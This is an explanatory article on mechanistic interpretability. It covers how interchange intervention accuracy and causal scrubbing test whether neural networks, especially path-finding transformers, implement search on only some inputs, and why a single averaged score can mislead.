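# Testing whether a neural network searches on only some inputs: interchange intervention accuracy, thresholds, input distributions and subsets

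## Interchange interventions and the claim that a network searches

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how well a proposed algorithm describes what happens inside a neural network. A researcher who suspects that a network solves a task in certain steps writes those steps as a small program. The researcher then copies internal values from the network's run on one input into its run on another, and counts how often the output matches the program's prediction. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine-learning research that tries to describe trained networks as understandable algorithms.

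One algorithm researchers look for is search, which means working through possible steps before choosing one. A network may search on some inputs and use a rule that needs less computation on the rest. Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as a single average, which for such a network mixes the two kinds of input. Whether they conclude that the network searches then depends heavily on the threshold they set for that average and on which inputs they include.

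### Search and shortcuts

The word "search" has stricter and looser senses. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (a box-pushing puzzle), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a search algorithm strictly, as one that generates multiple possible plans (whole or partial), evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. A plan, by contrast, is just a sequence of future actions. A network can hold a plan and act on it without having compared it with any other, and they tentatively interpret their own network this way.

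Studies of path-finding need a wider definition of a search claim, which is the hypothesis that a network generates or traverses candidate steps internally and uses the result to choose its output. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) examines a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) trained to find paths in trees. The network receives a tree as a shuffled list of edges, together with the root and one leaf as the goal, and outputs the path from root to goal. The paper's hypothesis is that the network starts at the goal and climbs towards the root, one edge per layer. This meets the wider definition because the network traverses steps, but it does not meet the strict one, because each node in a tree has only one parent and the climb never has to choose between alternatives.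 An IIA score cannot settle whether the climb counts as search, since people who disagree about that could accept the same account of the steps.

A shortcut, or heuristic, is a rule that takes less computation than search and gives the right output on many inputs without the search steps. In the tree task, one possible shortcut is to step from the root into whichever branch holds more nodes. This would often be right, because the goal is a leaf and the larger branch usually holds more of the leaves. Whenever the goal is in the larger branch, this rule and the climb from the goal give the same first step.

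Test accuracy therefore cannot show which of the two a network uses on those trees. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, borrow a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr. His algorithmic level lies between the input-output function and the individual weights, and it describes the intermediate steps. A claim that a network searches is about this level. The journal version of the paper, *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, adds that any input-output behaviour fits a model that connects inputs directly to outputs. Harder test sets help somewhat, since a researcher can pick trees on which the larger-branch rule fails, but this only excludes shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

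### Swapping internal states

The alternative is to intervene on the steps themselves, which requires specifying them exactly. A high-level model is the hypothesised algorithm written as a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with its possible values and a rule that computes it from other variables. For the tree task, the inputs are the edges, the root and the goal. An intermediate variable holds the goal's parent. The output rule climbs from that parent until it reaches a child of the root, and returns that child. If the goal's parent is the root, the rule returns the goal itself. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a theoretical study of the same task, explains why the algorithm starts at the goal. A parent may have several children, so a network at the root can't determine which child leads to the goal. It has to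 find the path from the goal to the root first and then reverse it.

An alignment is the stated correspondence between a variable of the high-level model and a part of the network's activations, the numbers its units produce when processing an input. Brinkmann and colleagues hypothesize that the attention head in the second layer (a component that moves information between positions in the text) writes the goal's parent into the last position of the prompt. Under this hypothesis, the goal's parent would align with that head's output.

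An alignment also has to specify which pattern of activations stands for which value. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* does this by running the same input through the network and the high-level model, and taking the network's pattern to stand for the high-level model's value. If two inputs produce the same pattern but different values, the hypothesis has already failed under that alignment.

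An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source input and records the aligned activations, then runs it on the base input with those activations fixed to the recorded values and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. The researcher also runs the high-level model on the base input, with the corresponding variable fixed to the value it takes on the source input. If the hypothesis is right, the network and the high-level model produce the same output.

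This is a more demanding test than probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read a quantity off the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2022) points out that it does not guarantee that the information plays any causal role in the network's behavior.

### An example with two trees

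Take these two inputs to the path-finding task, each with A as the root.

| | Base tree | Source tree |
|---|---|---|
| Children of A | B and C | B and C |
| Children of B | D and E | F and E |
| Children of C | F and G | D and G |
| Remaining edge | D to H | F to K |
| Goal | H | K |
| Goal's parent | D | F |
| Correct first step | B | B |

On the base tree, the high-level model finds that the parent of H is D, moves up from D to B, identifies B as a child of the root, and outputs B. On the source tree, it moves from K to F to B and also outputs B.

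Suppose we now copy the goal's parent from the source into the base run. The variable then holds F instead of D, but the high-level model still uses the base tree's edges. F is under C in that tree, so the climb goes from F to C and the model outputs C.

Neither tree has C as its own answer. A network that steps into the larger branch would still answer B after the swap, because the branch under B has three nodes, the branch under C has two, and the swap changes neither. A network whose aligned activations hold only the finished answer "go to B", and not a parent, would also answer B, because the swap copies over the source's answer, which is B. Either network would have to malfunction in a particular way to answer C. A network that climbs from the goal's parent would answer C when working normally, because it takes F from one tree and looks up F's position in the other.

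A base and source like these form a discriminating pair, one for which the search hypothesis predicts an output that differs from both the base's own answer and the source's. Many pairs are not discriminating. If K's parent in the source tree were E, the swap would copy E, which lies under B in the base tree, and the predicted output would be B. This is the base's own answer, so a network would pass even if the swap had no effect on it.

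A single result on a discriminating pair is ambiguous. The root has only two children, so a network that the swap had merely disrupted might answer C half the time, and ruling that out takes many pairs. The answer B could mean that the network uses a shortcut on the base tree, or that it climbs from the goal's parent but stores the parent somewhere the researcher didn't look.

### The accuracy

IIA is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output equals the output of the high-level model under the matching intervention. For one variable V and a set of inputs X, Geiger and colleagues define it over all ordered pairs of base b and source s:

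$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b \in X}\sum_{s \in X} \mathbf{1}\Big[\,H\big(b;\ V \leftarrow V(s)\big) = \kappa\big(N(b;\ \Pi \leftarrow \Pi(s))\big)\Big]$$

Here H(b; V ← V(s)) is the high-level model's output on b with V fixed to its value on s, and N(b; Π ← Π(s)) is the network's raw scores on b with the aligned activations Π fixed to their values on s. The function κ turns those scores into an answer, usually by taking the highest, and the bracket is 1 when the two sides are equal and 0 otherwise. A value of 1 over every pair means that the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network with respect to that variable: a swap in either always has the same effect as the matching swap in the other.

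The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs, so in practice researchers sample them. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* defines IIA as an expected value under a probability distribution over interventions, so IIA depends on the distribution chosen. When the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is just the rate at which the network and the high-level model give the same answers.

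Geiger and colleagues illustrate the gap between ordinary accuracy and IIA with a network small enough to check by hand. It computes the logical AND of two inputs p and q, each 1 for true or 0 for false. Its two hidden units are

$$h_1 = 0.45p + 0.05q, \qquad h_2 = 0.05p + 0.5q,$$

and it answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ − 1 is above zero. That happens only for the input (1, 1), so the network is right on all four possible inputs. The high-level model stores p in one variable and q in another and then takes their AND. The alignment pairs the first variable with h₁ and the second with h₂.

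Suppose we copy the first variable from the source (1, 0) into the base (0, 1). The high-level model then has a true p from the source and a true q from the base, so it outputs "true". The network adds 0.45 from the source to 0.5 from the base, subtracts 1, gets −0.05 and outputs "false". The four inputs form 16 ordered pairs, and swapping each of the two variables separately gives 32 swaps. Six of them fail, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

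That figure overstates how well the network matches the high-level model. The high-level model outputs "true" on only 8 of the 32 swaps, and the network matches it on 2 of those 8. A network whose output never changed under any swap would match on 24 of the 32, or 75%. Only two of the 32 swaps, the one just worked through and its mirror image, are discriminating in the sense of the tree example, and the network fails both.

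The same example shows that two networks can give identical outputs but differ in IIA. Geiger and colleagues trained the network on a failing swap, with the high-level model's output as the target. After a single update, the weights had shifted slightly (0.45 became 0.5012, for instance) and the IIA was 100%. The network's answers on all four possible inputs were unchanged, but under this alignment only the updated network has the structure of the algorithm.

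### Learning where to look

A low IIA may also mean that the alignment is wrong. Networks often spread a quantity over many units, so that it lies along some direction in the space of activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for that direction by learning a rotation. For each training pair, the procedure multiplies the base's and the source's activations by a rotation matrix, overwrites a chosen number of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, rotates the result back and lets the network finish its run. It compares the output with what the high-level model gives under the matching intervention, and gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the difference. The network's weights and the high-level model stay frozen. The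 researcher still picks the layer and the number of coordinates. The learned rotation, with its chosen coordinates, is the alignment map.

They illustrate this with another AND network, whose first layer rotates the input vector (p, q) by 20 degrees. Copying the first hidden unit from (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) gives roughly 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs "false" where the high-level model outputs "true". Rotating the hidden vector back by 20 degrees makes its first coordinate equal to p. Swaps on that coordinate give the predicted outputs, and the IIA is 100%. The network had the right structure all along, and the earlier swap failed because of the alignment.

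The method can also distinguish algorithms that agree on every answer. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (equal or unequal), then tested three high-level models that all solve the task perfectly. A model that computes both equality relations reached an IIA of 1.00 in the network's first layer, compared with 0.60 for the best alignment found by brute-force search over groups of units. A model that stores the first object stayed near chance (0.5). But a model that computes only the first pair's equality scored as high as 0.99. It describes only part of the first model's procedure, so even a score that high does not show that a description is complete.

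When the alignment is learned, gradient descent may find a rotation that produces the right outputs from structure the network never uses. Geiger and colleagues tested for this by applying the method to untrained networks with random weights, which perform at chance on the task. It could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They take this as evidence that the method does not create new behaviour. That is fair for layers of ordinary size, but an IIA from a very wide layer needs to be compared with one from an untrained network.

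### Causal scrubbing and loss recovered

The path-finding study by Brinkmann and colleagues uses causal scrubbing and does not report IIA. Redwood Research set out this related test in a 2022 post, *Causal Scrubbing*. A hypothesis in causal scrubbing consists of a graph of the network's computation, a second graph for the interpretation, and a mapping from the nodes of the second graph to the corresponding nodes of the first.

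The test draws an input at random and works backwards from the network's output. It replaces each activation that has a meaning under the hypothesis with the activation from another random input on which the interpreted variable has the same value, while replacements for activations considered irrelevant can come from any input. The procedure repeats this at each earlier stage, so one run may combine activations from many inputs (up to 51 in one of Redwood's experiments). If the hypothesis is right, these replacements should not change the network's loss, which is its average prediction error.

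In the tree example, this means that activations carrying D as the goal's parent may come from any other tree in which the goal's parent is D. Replacing D with F, the swap that made the example informative, is not allowed. Brinkmann and colleagues apply the idea one attention head at a time. On their hypothesis the head in layer ℓ writes the node that lies ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. They therefore generate two trees that share this node, replace the head's output on one tree with its output on the other, and measure the loss. They report the result as loss recovered:

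$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

L_model is the loss of the intact network, and L_scrubbed is its loss after the replacements. L_random is the loss of a baseline model that gives every possible output the same score. The result is 1 when the replacements leave the loss unchanged and 0 when they raise it to the baseline's.

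Redwood Research uses a different baseline in its appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, the network's loss when the correct labels are shuffled among the inputs. This is higher than the loss of an uninformed but well-calibrated guess, because a confident network incurs a large loss when it is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a network has a loss of 0.1 and a scrubbed loss of 1.1. The loss recovered is 63% against a uniform guess over 16 nodes, which has a loss of about 2.77, and 74% against a shuffled-label loss of 4. Redwood warns in the appendix that the percentage can exceed 100 or fall below zero and is "not very meaningful as a fraction". Loss recovered is for comparing hypotheses about one network under one baseline, and 90% loss recovered is not equivalent to 90% IIA.

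Even within one network, the score depends on how specific the hypothesis is, because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements and so has more chances to fail. Redwood Research tested a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. Testing one pair of claims about its mechanism recovered 88% of the performance, testing another pair recovered 84%, and testing all three claims together recovered 72%.

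Causal scrubbing swaps values that should be interchangeable and checks that the loss stays the same, whereas an interchange intervention can put in a different value and check that the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. If the network does not use an attention head, replacing the head's output leaves the loss unchanged, so a head-by-head scrubbing test gives a full score to any hypothesis about what the head writes. The full recursive version offers more protection against this error, since it also scrambles every route that the hypothesis leaves out. In an interchange intervention on a discriminating pair, such a hypothesis fails because the network keeps giving the base input's answer. Brinkmann and colleagues write that recovering most of the loss demonstrates that an activation corresponds to a particular variable. That is too strong for a single head without separate evidence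 that swapping in a different value changes the output as changing the variable would.

Unlike IIA, loss recovered depends on the network's confidence. If a replacement cuts the probability of the right answer from 99% to 60%, the loss rises, but the answer stays the same and the swap still counts as a full success under IIA. A few confidently wrong answers can also lower loss recovered a lot, even though only those few swaps count as failures under IIA.

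## What it means to implement search on only some inputs

Lucky guesses aside, a swap on a discriminating pair succeeds only if the network writes the hypothesised variable into the aligned activations on the source input, then reads it from there and uses it on the base input. A network that searches on only some inputs can fail at either step. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether a 70% success rate for swaps would mean that the hypothesis is mostly right or completely misleading.

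### Five kinds of network with a middling score

At least five kinds of network can produce an intermediate IIA. They differ in the results of swaps on search inputs, where the network runs the hypothesised search, and on shortcut inputs, where it uses something else. The table gives the expected agreement with the search hypothesis on discriminating pairs.

| Kind of network | Both search inputs | Search base, shortcut source | Shortcut base, search source | Both shortcut inputs |
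|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches up to a depth limit | Mostly high | Mostly high | Depends on the copied value | Depends on the copied value |
| Searches when a feature of the input switches search on | High | High or low, depending on what the switch controls | Low | Low |
| Runs search and shortcut together, and both move the output | High | Mostly high | Low to middling | Low to middling |
| Computes the search but does not use it | Low | Low | Low | Low |
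| Matches the hypothesis loosely on every input | Middling | Middling | Middling | Middling |

When a network can search only to a limited depth, the success of a swap can depend more on the copied value than on whether the network searches on the inputs. In the path-finding task, a transformer that climbs one edge per layer, as Brinkmann and colleagues hypothesize, has too few layers for deep trees. Suppose it can climb three edges from the goal's parent, and steps into the larger branch if it has not reached a child of the root by then. It still writes the goal's parent on a deep tree, because the climb starts there, so deep trees work as sources. A deep tree can also work as a base if the copied parent lies only two edges below that tree's root, because the network can then finish the climb. A swap between two inputs that the network searches on fails if the copied parent lies too deep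 in the base tree.

A network divides the inputs more sharply if it switches between methods. It might climb only when the branches under the root are equally large, and otherwise step into the larger one. Pîslar and colleagues represent such networks with a combined causal model, which divides the inputs into groups and gives each group its own intermediate variables. On any given input, the variables of the other groups are null. In one of their examples, a program adds three numbers, X, Y and Z. It adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and all three at once when X is larger.

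When the base input uses search and the source input uses the shortcut, the result of the swap depends on what the switch controls. If the switch stops the network from writing the goal's parent, the swap copies nothing useful and fails. If the network writes the parent on every input and the switch only determines whether later layers read it, the swap succeeds. If the switch is in the swapped activations, copying from a search source could turn the search on in a shortcut base, and the "low" in the table would be wrong.

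A network may also run a search and a shortcut together. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that language models combine mechanisms in this way, although none of those mechanisms is a search. Their base prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and ends with a question about Tim. The source prompt matches Joe with ale, Ann with pie and Pete with jam, and ends with a question about Ann. After the swap, a network that had stored the position of the queried pair would answer "jam", which is second in the base prompt. One that had stored the name Ann would answer "ale", and one that had stored a pointer to the source's answer would answer "pie".

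In lists of 20 such groups, the language model Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on position for groups near the ends of the list, but position accounted for only about 20% of its behaviour in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a causal model that adds up weighted contributions from all three mechanisms. Its predicted output probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the network's (1 being identical), compared with 0.44 for a model that used position alone.

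If a path-finding network added the contributions of a climb and a larger-branch rule in this way, a swap would replace only the climb's contribution, so agreement would fall gradually as the base tree's branches became more unequal. "Search inputs" would then have to mean inputs on which the climb outweighs the larger-branch rule when the two disagree, and no sharp boundary would separate them from other inputs.

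Probe results can be misleading when a network computes the search but doesn't use it. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes an analogous case in image classification. One internal bit gave the correct size for 99.0% of the digits in a test, so a probe would have supported the researchers' hypothesis. But flipping the bit changed nothing, because the output never used it. A path-finding network like this would fail on nearly every discriminating pair. It could still get a middling IIA if most pairs were not discriminating, just as a network whose output never changed would have scored 75% in the earlier AND example.

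The remaining possibility is that the network matches the algorithm only approximately on every input, for instance because the alignment map captures most of the variable but not all of it. Dividing the inputs into groups would not then produce a large group in which every swap succeeds. If every swap among 1,000 inputs succeeded independently with a probability of 0.75, the largest group without a failed swap would have fewer than 20 members.

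Pîslar and colleagues faced this ambiguity in GPT-2 small, a language model that they trained to add three numbers. They found that hypotheses about partial sums had a middling IIA in its middle layers, and concluded that the network represents different quantities for different inputs. The averages alone do not support this conclusion, because a hypothesis that loosely matched the network on every input could produce the same averages. They had stronger evidence from sizeable groups of inputs on which a hypothesis held with no failed swaps.

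### An invented example

Suppose a network searches on 80% of its inputs and uses a shortcut on the other 20%. A researcher draws bases and sources independently and tests only discriminating pairs, and this restriction happens to leave the 80/20 split unchanged. The agreement for each combination of base and source is given below, with its share of all pairs in brackets. All the figures are invented.

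| | Search source | Shortcut source |
|---|---|---|
| Search base | 0.98 (64%) | 0.40 (16%) |
| Shortcut base | 0.30 (16%) | 0.25 (4%) |

The overall IIA weights each agreement by its share of the pairs:

$$0.64 \times 0.98 + 0.16 \times 0.40 + 0.16 \times 0.30 + 0.04 \times 0.25 \approx 0.75$$

The search hypothesis describes the network almost perfectly when both inputs are search inputs and badly otherwise. A switched search would produce roughly this pattern if the network usually failed to write the variable on shortcut inputs. If the root has four children, chance would give a score of about 0.25, so the 0.25 for two shortcut inputs does not mean that the network searches on a quarter of shortcut inputs.

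### Why 0.75 is not a share of inputs

It is tempting to conclude from an IIA of 0.75 that the network searches on three quarters of its inputs. The inference needs four premises:

1. Three quarters of the swaps gave the predicted output.
2. Every input is the base equally often.
3. If a swap succeeds, the network searches on the base input.
4. If a swap fails, the network does not search on the base input.

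In the example, the share of swaps that succeed (0.75) is close to the true share of inputs on which the network searches (0.80) only because two kinds of error partly cancel out. Random sampling makes every input the base equally often on average, but the result of a swap does not reliably show whether the network searches on the base. In 5.8% of all swaps, the base is a shortcut input and the swap succeeds anyway. In 10.9%, the network searches on the base but the swap fails, usually because the source is a shortcut input.

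Each swap tests a pair of inputs, so how IIA relates to the share of inputs on which the network searches depends on which pairs succeed. If swaps succeeded exactly when both inputs were search inputs, an IIA of 0.75 would imply that about 87% of inputs were search inputs, since 0.87 squared is about 0.75. If the hypothesis instead matched the network only approximately on every input, the same IIA would not correspond to any share of inputs.

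Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, give a real case in which the inference fails. They trained GPT-2 small to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each o is a true-or-false comparison between two input tokens. They then tested whether one location in the network held the final answer, and found an IIA of about 0.78. The location actually held o₃, and the network computed "o₁ and o₂" elsewhere, so the IIA did not mean that the location held the final answer on 78% of inputs.

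When Li and colleagues divided the inputs by whether "o₁ and o₂" was true, swaps within either group nearly always succeeded and swaps between the groups often failed. A rough calculation shows how this leads to a score near 0.78. If the three comparisons are independent and each is true half the time, "o₁ and o₂" is true on a quarter of inputs. The base and source then belong to the same group in 62.5% of pairs, and all of those swaps succeed. Swaps in the other 37.5% succeed half the time, so the IIA is about 0.81. This calculation does not include any share of inputs on which the location holds the final answer.

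A failed swap also doesn't show whether the network failed to write the variable or failed to read it. In the invented example, the network can evidently read the variable on search bases, because swaps into them from search sources succeed 98% of the time. Swaps from shortcut sources into the same bases succeed only 40% of the time, so the network probably fails to write the variable properly on shortcut inputs. It may not compute the goal's parent at all, or may store it somewhere else. When a swap from a search source into a shortcut base fails, the network probably failed to read the variable, because the source run wrote it properly.

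Any pair of inputs therefore allows two tests, one in each direction. Pîslar and colleagues score a pair 0, 0.5 or 1 according to how many directions succeed, while Li and colleagues count a pair as consistent only if both do. Neither score shows which direction failed. Averaging each input's results as a base separately from its results as a source keeps that information. In the example, shortcut inputs average 0.29 as bases and 0.37 as sources, while search inputs average 0.86 and 0.84. If the network wrote the variable on every input but read it only on search inputs, shortcut inputs would score poorly as bases, but as sources they would score about as well as search inputs.

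### Three readings of "the network searches"

The claim that a network searches can mean that it searches on every input, on most inputs, or on a stated class of inputs.

The claim that a network searches on every input corresponds to exact causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues describe this as all-or-nothing, so a single failed swap refutes the combination of hypothesis and alignment. An average is a poor measure here because it can be high even if every swap involving some rare kind of input fails. Geiger and colleagues mention an alternative by Beckers and colleagues that takes the largest discrepancy over all interventions. But testing a sample of swaps cannot rule out failures outside that sample. If 300 randomly chosen swaps all succeed, a researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of swaps fail, but those failures could include every swap on a very deep tree.

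In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much more evidence universal claims can require, although their claims are about parts of a network, not inputs. They could show that some small set of attention heads was enough to carry an answer by finding one such set, and certifying claims of this type took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. Showing that no pair of heads was enough meant ruling out every pair, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. Similarly, a group of inputs on which swaps reliably succeed is good evidence that a network searches on some inputs, but a claim about every input also requires ruling out exceptions.

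To claim that a network searches on most inputs, a researcher has to classify individual inputs and find the share on which it searches. Classifying an input takes many swaps, some with that input as the base and others with it as the source. The researcher also has to sample inputs from a stated distribution, because a network may search on most of the trees in one collection and few of those in another. Pîslar and colleagues report a share of this kind, which they call strength, separately from IIA. Strength is the share of inputs for which a hypothesis makes a claim about internal steps and not only about the output. In the invented example, the hypothesis that the network searches on every input has a strength of 1 and an IIA of 0.75. Restricting the hypothesis to the search inputs lowers its strength to 0.80 and raises the IIA on those inputs to 0.98. Together, the 0.80 and the 0.98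 support the claim that the network searches on most inputs, which the IIA of 0.75 could not do alone.

For a network that searches only sometimes, a claim about a stated class of inputs, such as "the network searches when the goal is at most four edges from the root", is more useful because it predicts what the network will do on new inputs. The researcher must be able to tell whether an input belongs to the class without running any swaps on it, and swaps between new members of the class must succeed. If the claim is that the network searches only on this class, swaps into bases outside it should fail. Ideally the network would still give the shortcut's answer after those swaps, since erratic answers might only mean that the swap had disrupted the network.

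Li and colleagues tested a class of this kind for the hypothesis that Gemma 2 2B retrieves items from a list by position. With ten groups in each list, swaps succeeded in both directions for only 24% of pairs. The failures were concentrated in the middle of the list, which suggested that the hypothesis holds when the question is about one of the first three groups or the last. On new inputs that fit this rule, 90% of swaps succeeded. When a classifier selected inputs using the network's internal features instead of position, 98% succeeded. Unlike the classifier, the position rule lets a reader determine whether a new list belongs to the class before running the network.

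## Path-finding transformers: search up to a depth and heuristics beyond it

The path-finding transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues analysed in 2024 is the clearest known example of a network that searches only to a limited depth. When the goal is at most five edges away, it climbs the tree from the goal to its current position. On longer paths, it combines several partial climbs with a simple rule about leaves. The study reports its main results by path length, which shows where each part of the explanation holds.

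### The task and the network

Each tree has 16 nodes, and no node has more than two children. The transformer has six layers with one attention head each, and about 1.2 million parameters. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it on 150,000 random trees and tested it on 15,000 others, and it produced the complete correct path 99.7% of the time. Memorisation cannot explain this accuracy, since their formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ labelled trees of this size.

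The transformer outputs one node at a time and cannot write down intermediate steps, so it has to compute each move in a single pass through its six layers. Whether a move is within the five-edge limit depends on the number of edges between the current node and the goal, which shrinks by one with every move. If the goal is eight edges from the root, the first three moves are beyond the limit and the last five are within it. The same tree can therefore supply both search inputs and shortcut inputs, so a researcher has to classify each tree together with the part of the path written so far.

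### Climbing one edge per layer

The prompt lists each edge as a parent followed by a child. The attention head in the first layer copies the parent into the child's position, which then holds the whole edge. To check this, Brinkmann and colleagues trained probes to identify the edge from the activations at the child's position. The probes' F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. The score reached only 0.19 at the parent's position, which comes before the child and so can't draw on it, because each position in this transformer can draw only on earlier ones. The first layer also copies the goal into the last position of the prompt, where the F1 score of a probe for the goal rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

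The heads in the later layers, which the paper calls "deduction heads", climb the tree from the goal to the current node. Each head takes the node that the previous layer wrote into the last position, finds the edge in which that node is the child, and copies the parent into the last position. In the base tree of the earlier example, the goal is H. The second layer finds the edge from D to H and writes D, the third layer writes B, and the fourth writes A, the current node. The network now has the whole path and can output B. Five layers follow the first, so the climb can cover at most five edges. If the current node is four edges from the goal, the climb is complete after the fifth layer, and the sixth layer's head does not act as a deduction head.

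The causal evidence comes from causal scrubbing, applied one head at a time. The test replaces a head's output on one tree with its output on another tree where the head should write the same node. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept close to 100% of its performance. This figure measures loss recovered rather than interchange intervention accuracy, so it does not show that inserting a different node would redirect the climb.

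On longer paths, the hypothesis still accounted for most of the behaviour of the heads in the first four layers. But replacing the outputs of the heads in the fifth and sixth layers made the network give confident wrong predictions, so the hypothesis is false for those two heads on long paths. The earlier heads may have scored well only because the output no longer depended on them.

### Partial climbs in spare positions

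The network still searches when the goal is more than five edges away. It climbs from other nodes as well as from the goal, using positions in the prompt that it does not need for anything else. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. They are commas, or tokens whose content the network has already copied elsewhere. The first layer copies a node of the tree into each register token, and the deduction heads climb from that node as they do from the goal.

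Suppose the climb from goal G has passed through C and reached B, and a register token holds a climb from B through E to A. The network can copy the second climb into the last position and join the two at B, which gives it the whole path from A to G. This is still search in the wider sense, but the narrower hypothesis that a single climb from the goal produces the answer fails on long paths.

The goal comes after the list of edges, so the climbs in the register tokens begin without information about it. Each register token tends to start from a particular node label. Position 36, for instance, usually starts from node 6, unless node 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared in the list. Since the labels are random, the starting points are effectively random places in the tree, and only some long paths will have a partial climb in the right place to cover the missing edges. Path length alone therefore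 does not determine whether the network can find the answer by search when the path is longer than five edges.

A probe recovered the expected partial climbs from the register tokens with an F1 score of 0.93. To test whether the network uses these climbs, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the contents of the register tokens after the fourth layer with those from another tree. They considered only moves where the current node has more than one child, and measured how far the replacement shifted the network's preference between the two trees' answers. The replacement had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, a minimal effect at five edges and a significant effect beyond that.

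This is good evidence that the register tokens matter only on long paths. It is weaker evidence about what they contribute because, unlike an interchange intervention, the experiment did not test a prediction about which node the network should choose after each replacement. The replacements also did not account for everything the network did on long paths, and Brinkmann and colleagues attribute part of the rest to a heuristic.

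### The rule about leaves

The heuristic favours children of the current node that are not leaves. The attention heads in the last two layers implement it by attending to every edge except those from the current node to its children. Each edge they attend to lowers the score of its child and raises the score of its parent.

| Node | Lowered as a child | Raised as a parent | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
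| Child of the current node, not a leaf | No | Yes | Up |
| Child of the current node, a leaf | No | No | Roughly none |
| Elsewhere, not a leaf | Yes | Yes | Roughly none |
| Elsewhere, a leaf | Yes | No | Down |

The heads also lower the score of every node already on the path, which makes the network less likely to go back. Probe results are consistent with this account. Probes could not identify the current node's children at all after the fourth layer, but after the sixth they identified them with an F1 score of 0.98, and identified which children are leaves with an F1 score of 0.96.

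Suppose the path in the earlier base tree has reached B, whose children are D and E. D has a child and E is a leaf, so the rule favours D. This is right when the goal is H but wrong when the goal is E. The rule does not help at the root, because neither B nor C is a leaf.

The rule works best on the long paths where the climb from the goal falls short. A path of ten edges uses 11 of the 16 nodes, so only five remain for side branches, and many of those branches will be single leaves. High accuracy on long paths is therefore poor evidence that the network searches that far.

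In an appendix, Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the causal scrubbing test with the rule and the register tokens included in the hypothesis. They left in place what the last two heads received from the register tokens and from the child positions of the edges. The network then kept most of its performance across all path lengths. This version of the test replaces less, so some improvement was to be expected. The result shows that the performance lost in the earlier test depended on those two routes, but the claim about what the routes carry still depends on the other evidence.

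The network was trained on shuffled edge lists, but Brinkmann and colleagues also limited their analysis to lists ordered from the leaves up to the root. Their preliminary observations suggest that other orders involve similar mechanisms with different register tokens. The order could still affect how far the network searches, because in a shuffled list an edge that a partial climb needs may come after the register token, which cannot use information from later positions. The results for longer paths may therefore carry over to shuffled lists less well than the five-edge limit does.

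### Sets of reachable nodes in larger graphs

Ma and Sojoudi (2026) note in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that trees largely remove the need for genuine search. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) used directed graphs without cycles, where a node can have several parents and several routes may lead to the goal. Their networks receive the graph, a start node and a goal node, and output the next node on a path from start to goal.

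They measure the difficulty of an input by its lookahead,

$$L = \min\{|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\},$$

where |P| is the length of the path from start to goal and the |S_i| are the lengths of the other paths that leave the start and share no further node with P. A network can find the right first step by following the correct branch to the goal, or by following every other branch until it ends. The lookahead is the smaller of the two depths.

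The training data determined how far the networks searched. Randomly generated graphs mostly have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and a network trained on them had low accuracy at a lookahead of 5, even though its training data included a few such inputs. Saparov and colleagues also built a balanced collection in which every lookahead up to 20 is equally common and simple cues, such as how many edges a node has, do not reveal the answer. A six-layer network trained on this collection was almost perfect at every lookahead. Another network of the same size, trained only up to a lookahead of 12, also managed 13 and 14 but nothing larger.

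The proposed algorithm works on all nodes at once. Each node's activations store the set of nodes that can be reached from it within some number of steps. Each layer merges this set with the set stored for a node at its edge. If node 1 can reach node 3 and node 3 can reach node 5, the merged set for node 1 includes node 5. The number of steps covered can double with every layer, whereas a deduction head adds one edge. Joining partial climbs in register tokens relies on the same idea.

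Saparov and colleagues tested this hypothesis one input at a time. They first identified which attention operations (transfers of information between two positions) the output depends on. To do this, they changed each attention weight in the last layer and marked the operation as important if the score of the network's answer fell by more than a threshold. They then worked backwards through the earlier layers in a similar way. Next, they altered the node labels and positions in the input to find which of these each operation depends on.

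The last stage runs forwards and counts an operation as explained only if earlier explained operations have brought the information it depends on to the two positions involved. The hypothesis explains an input if, for every node on the path from start to goal, a chain of merges carries information from that node's position in the first layer to the final position in the last layer.

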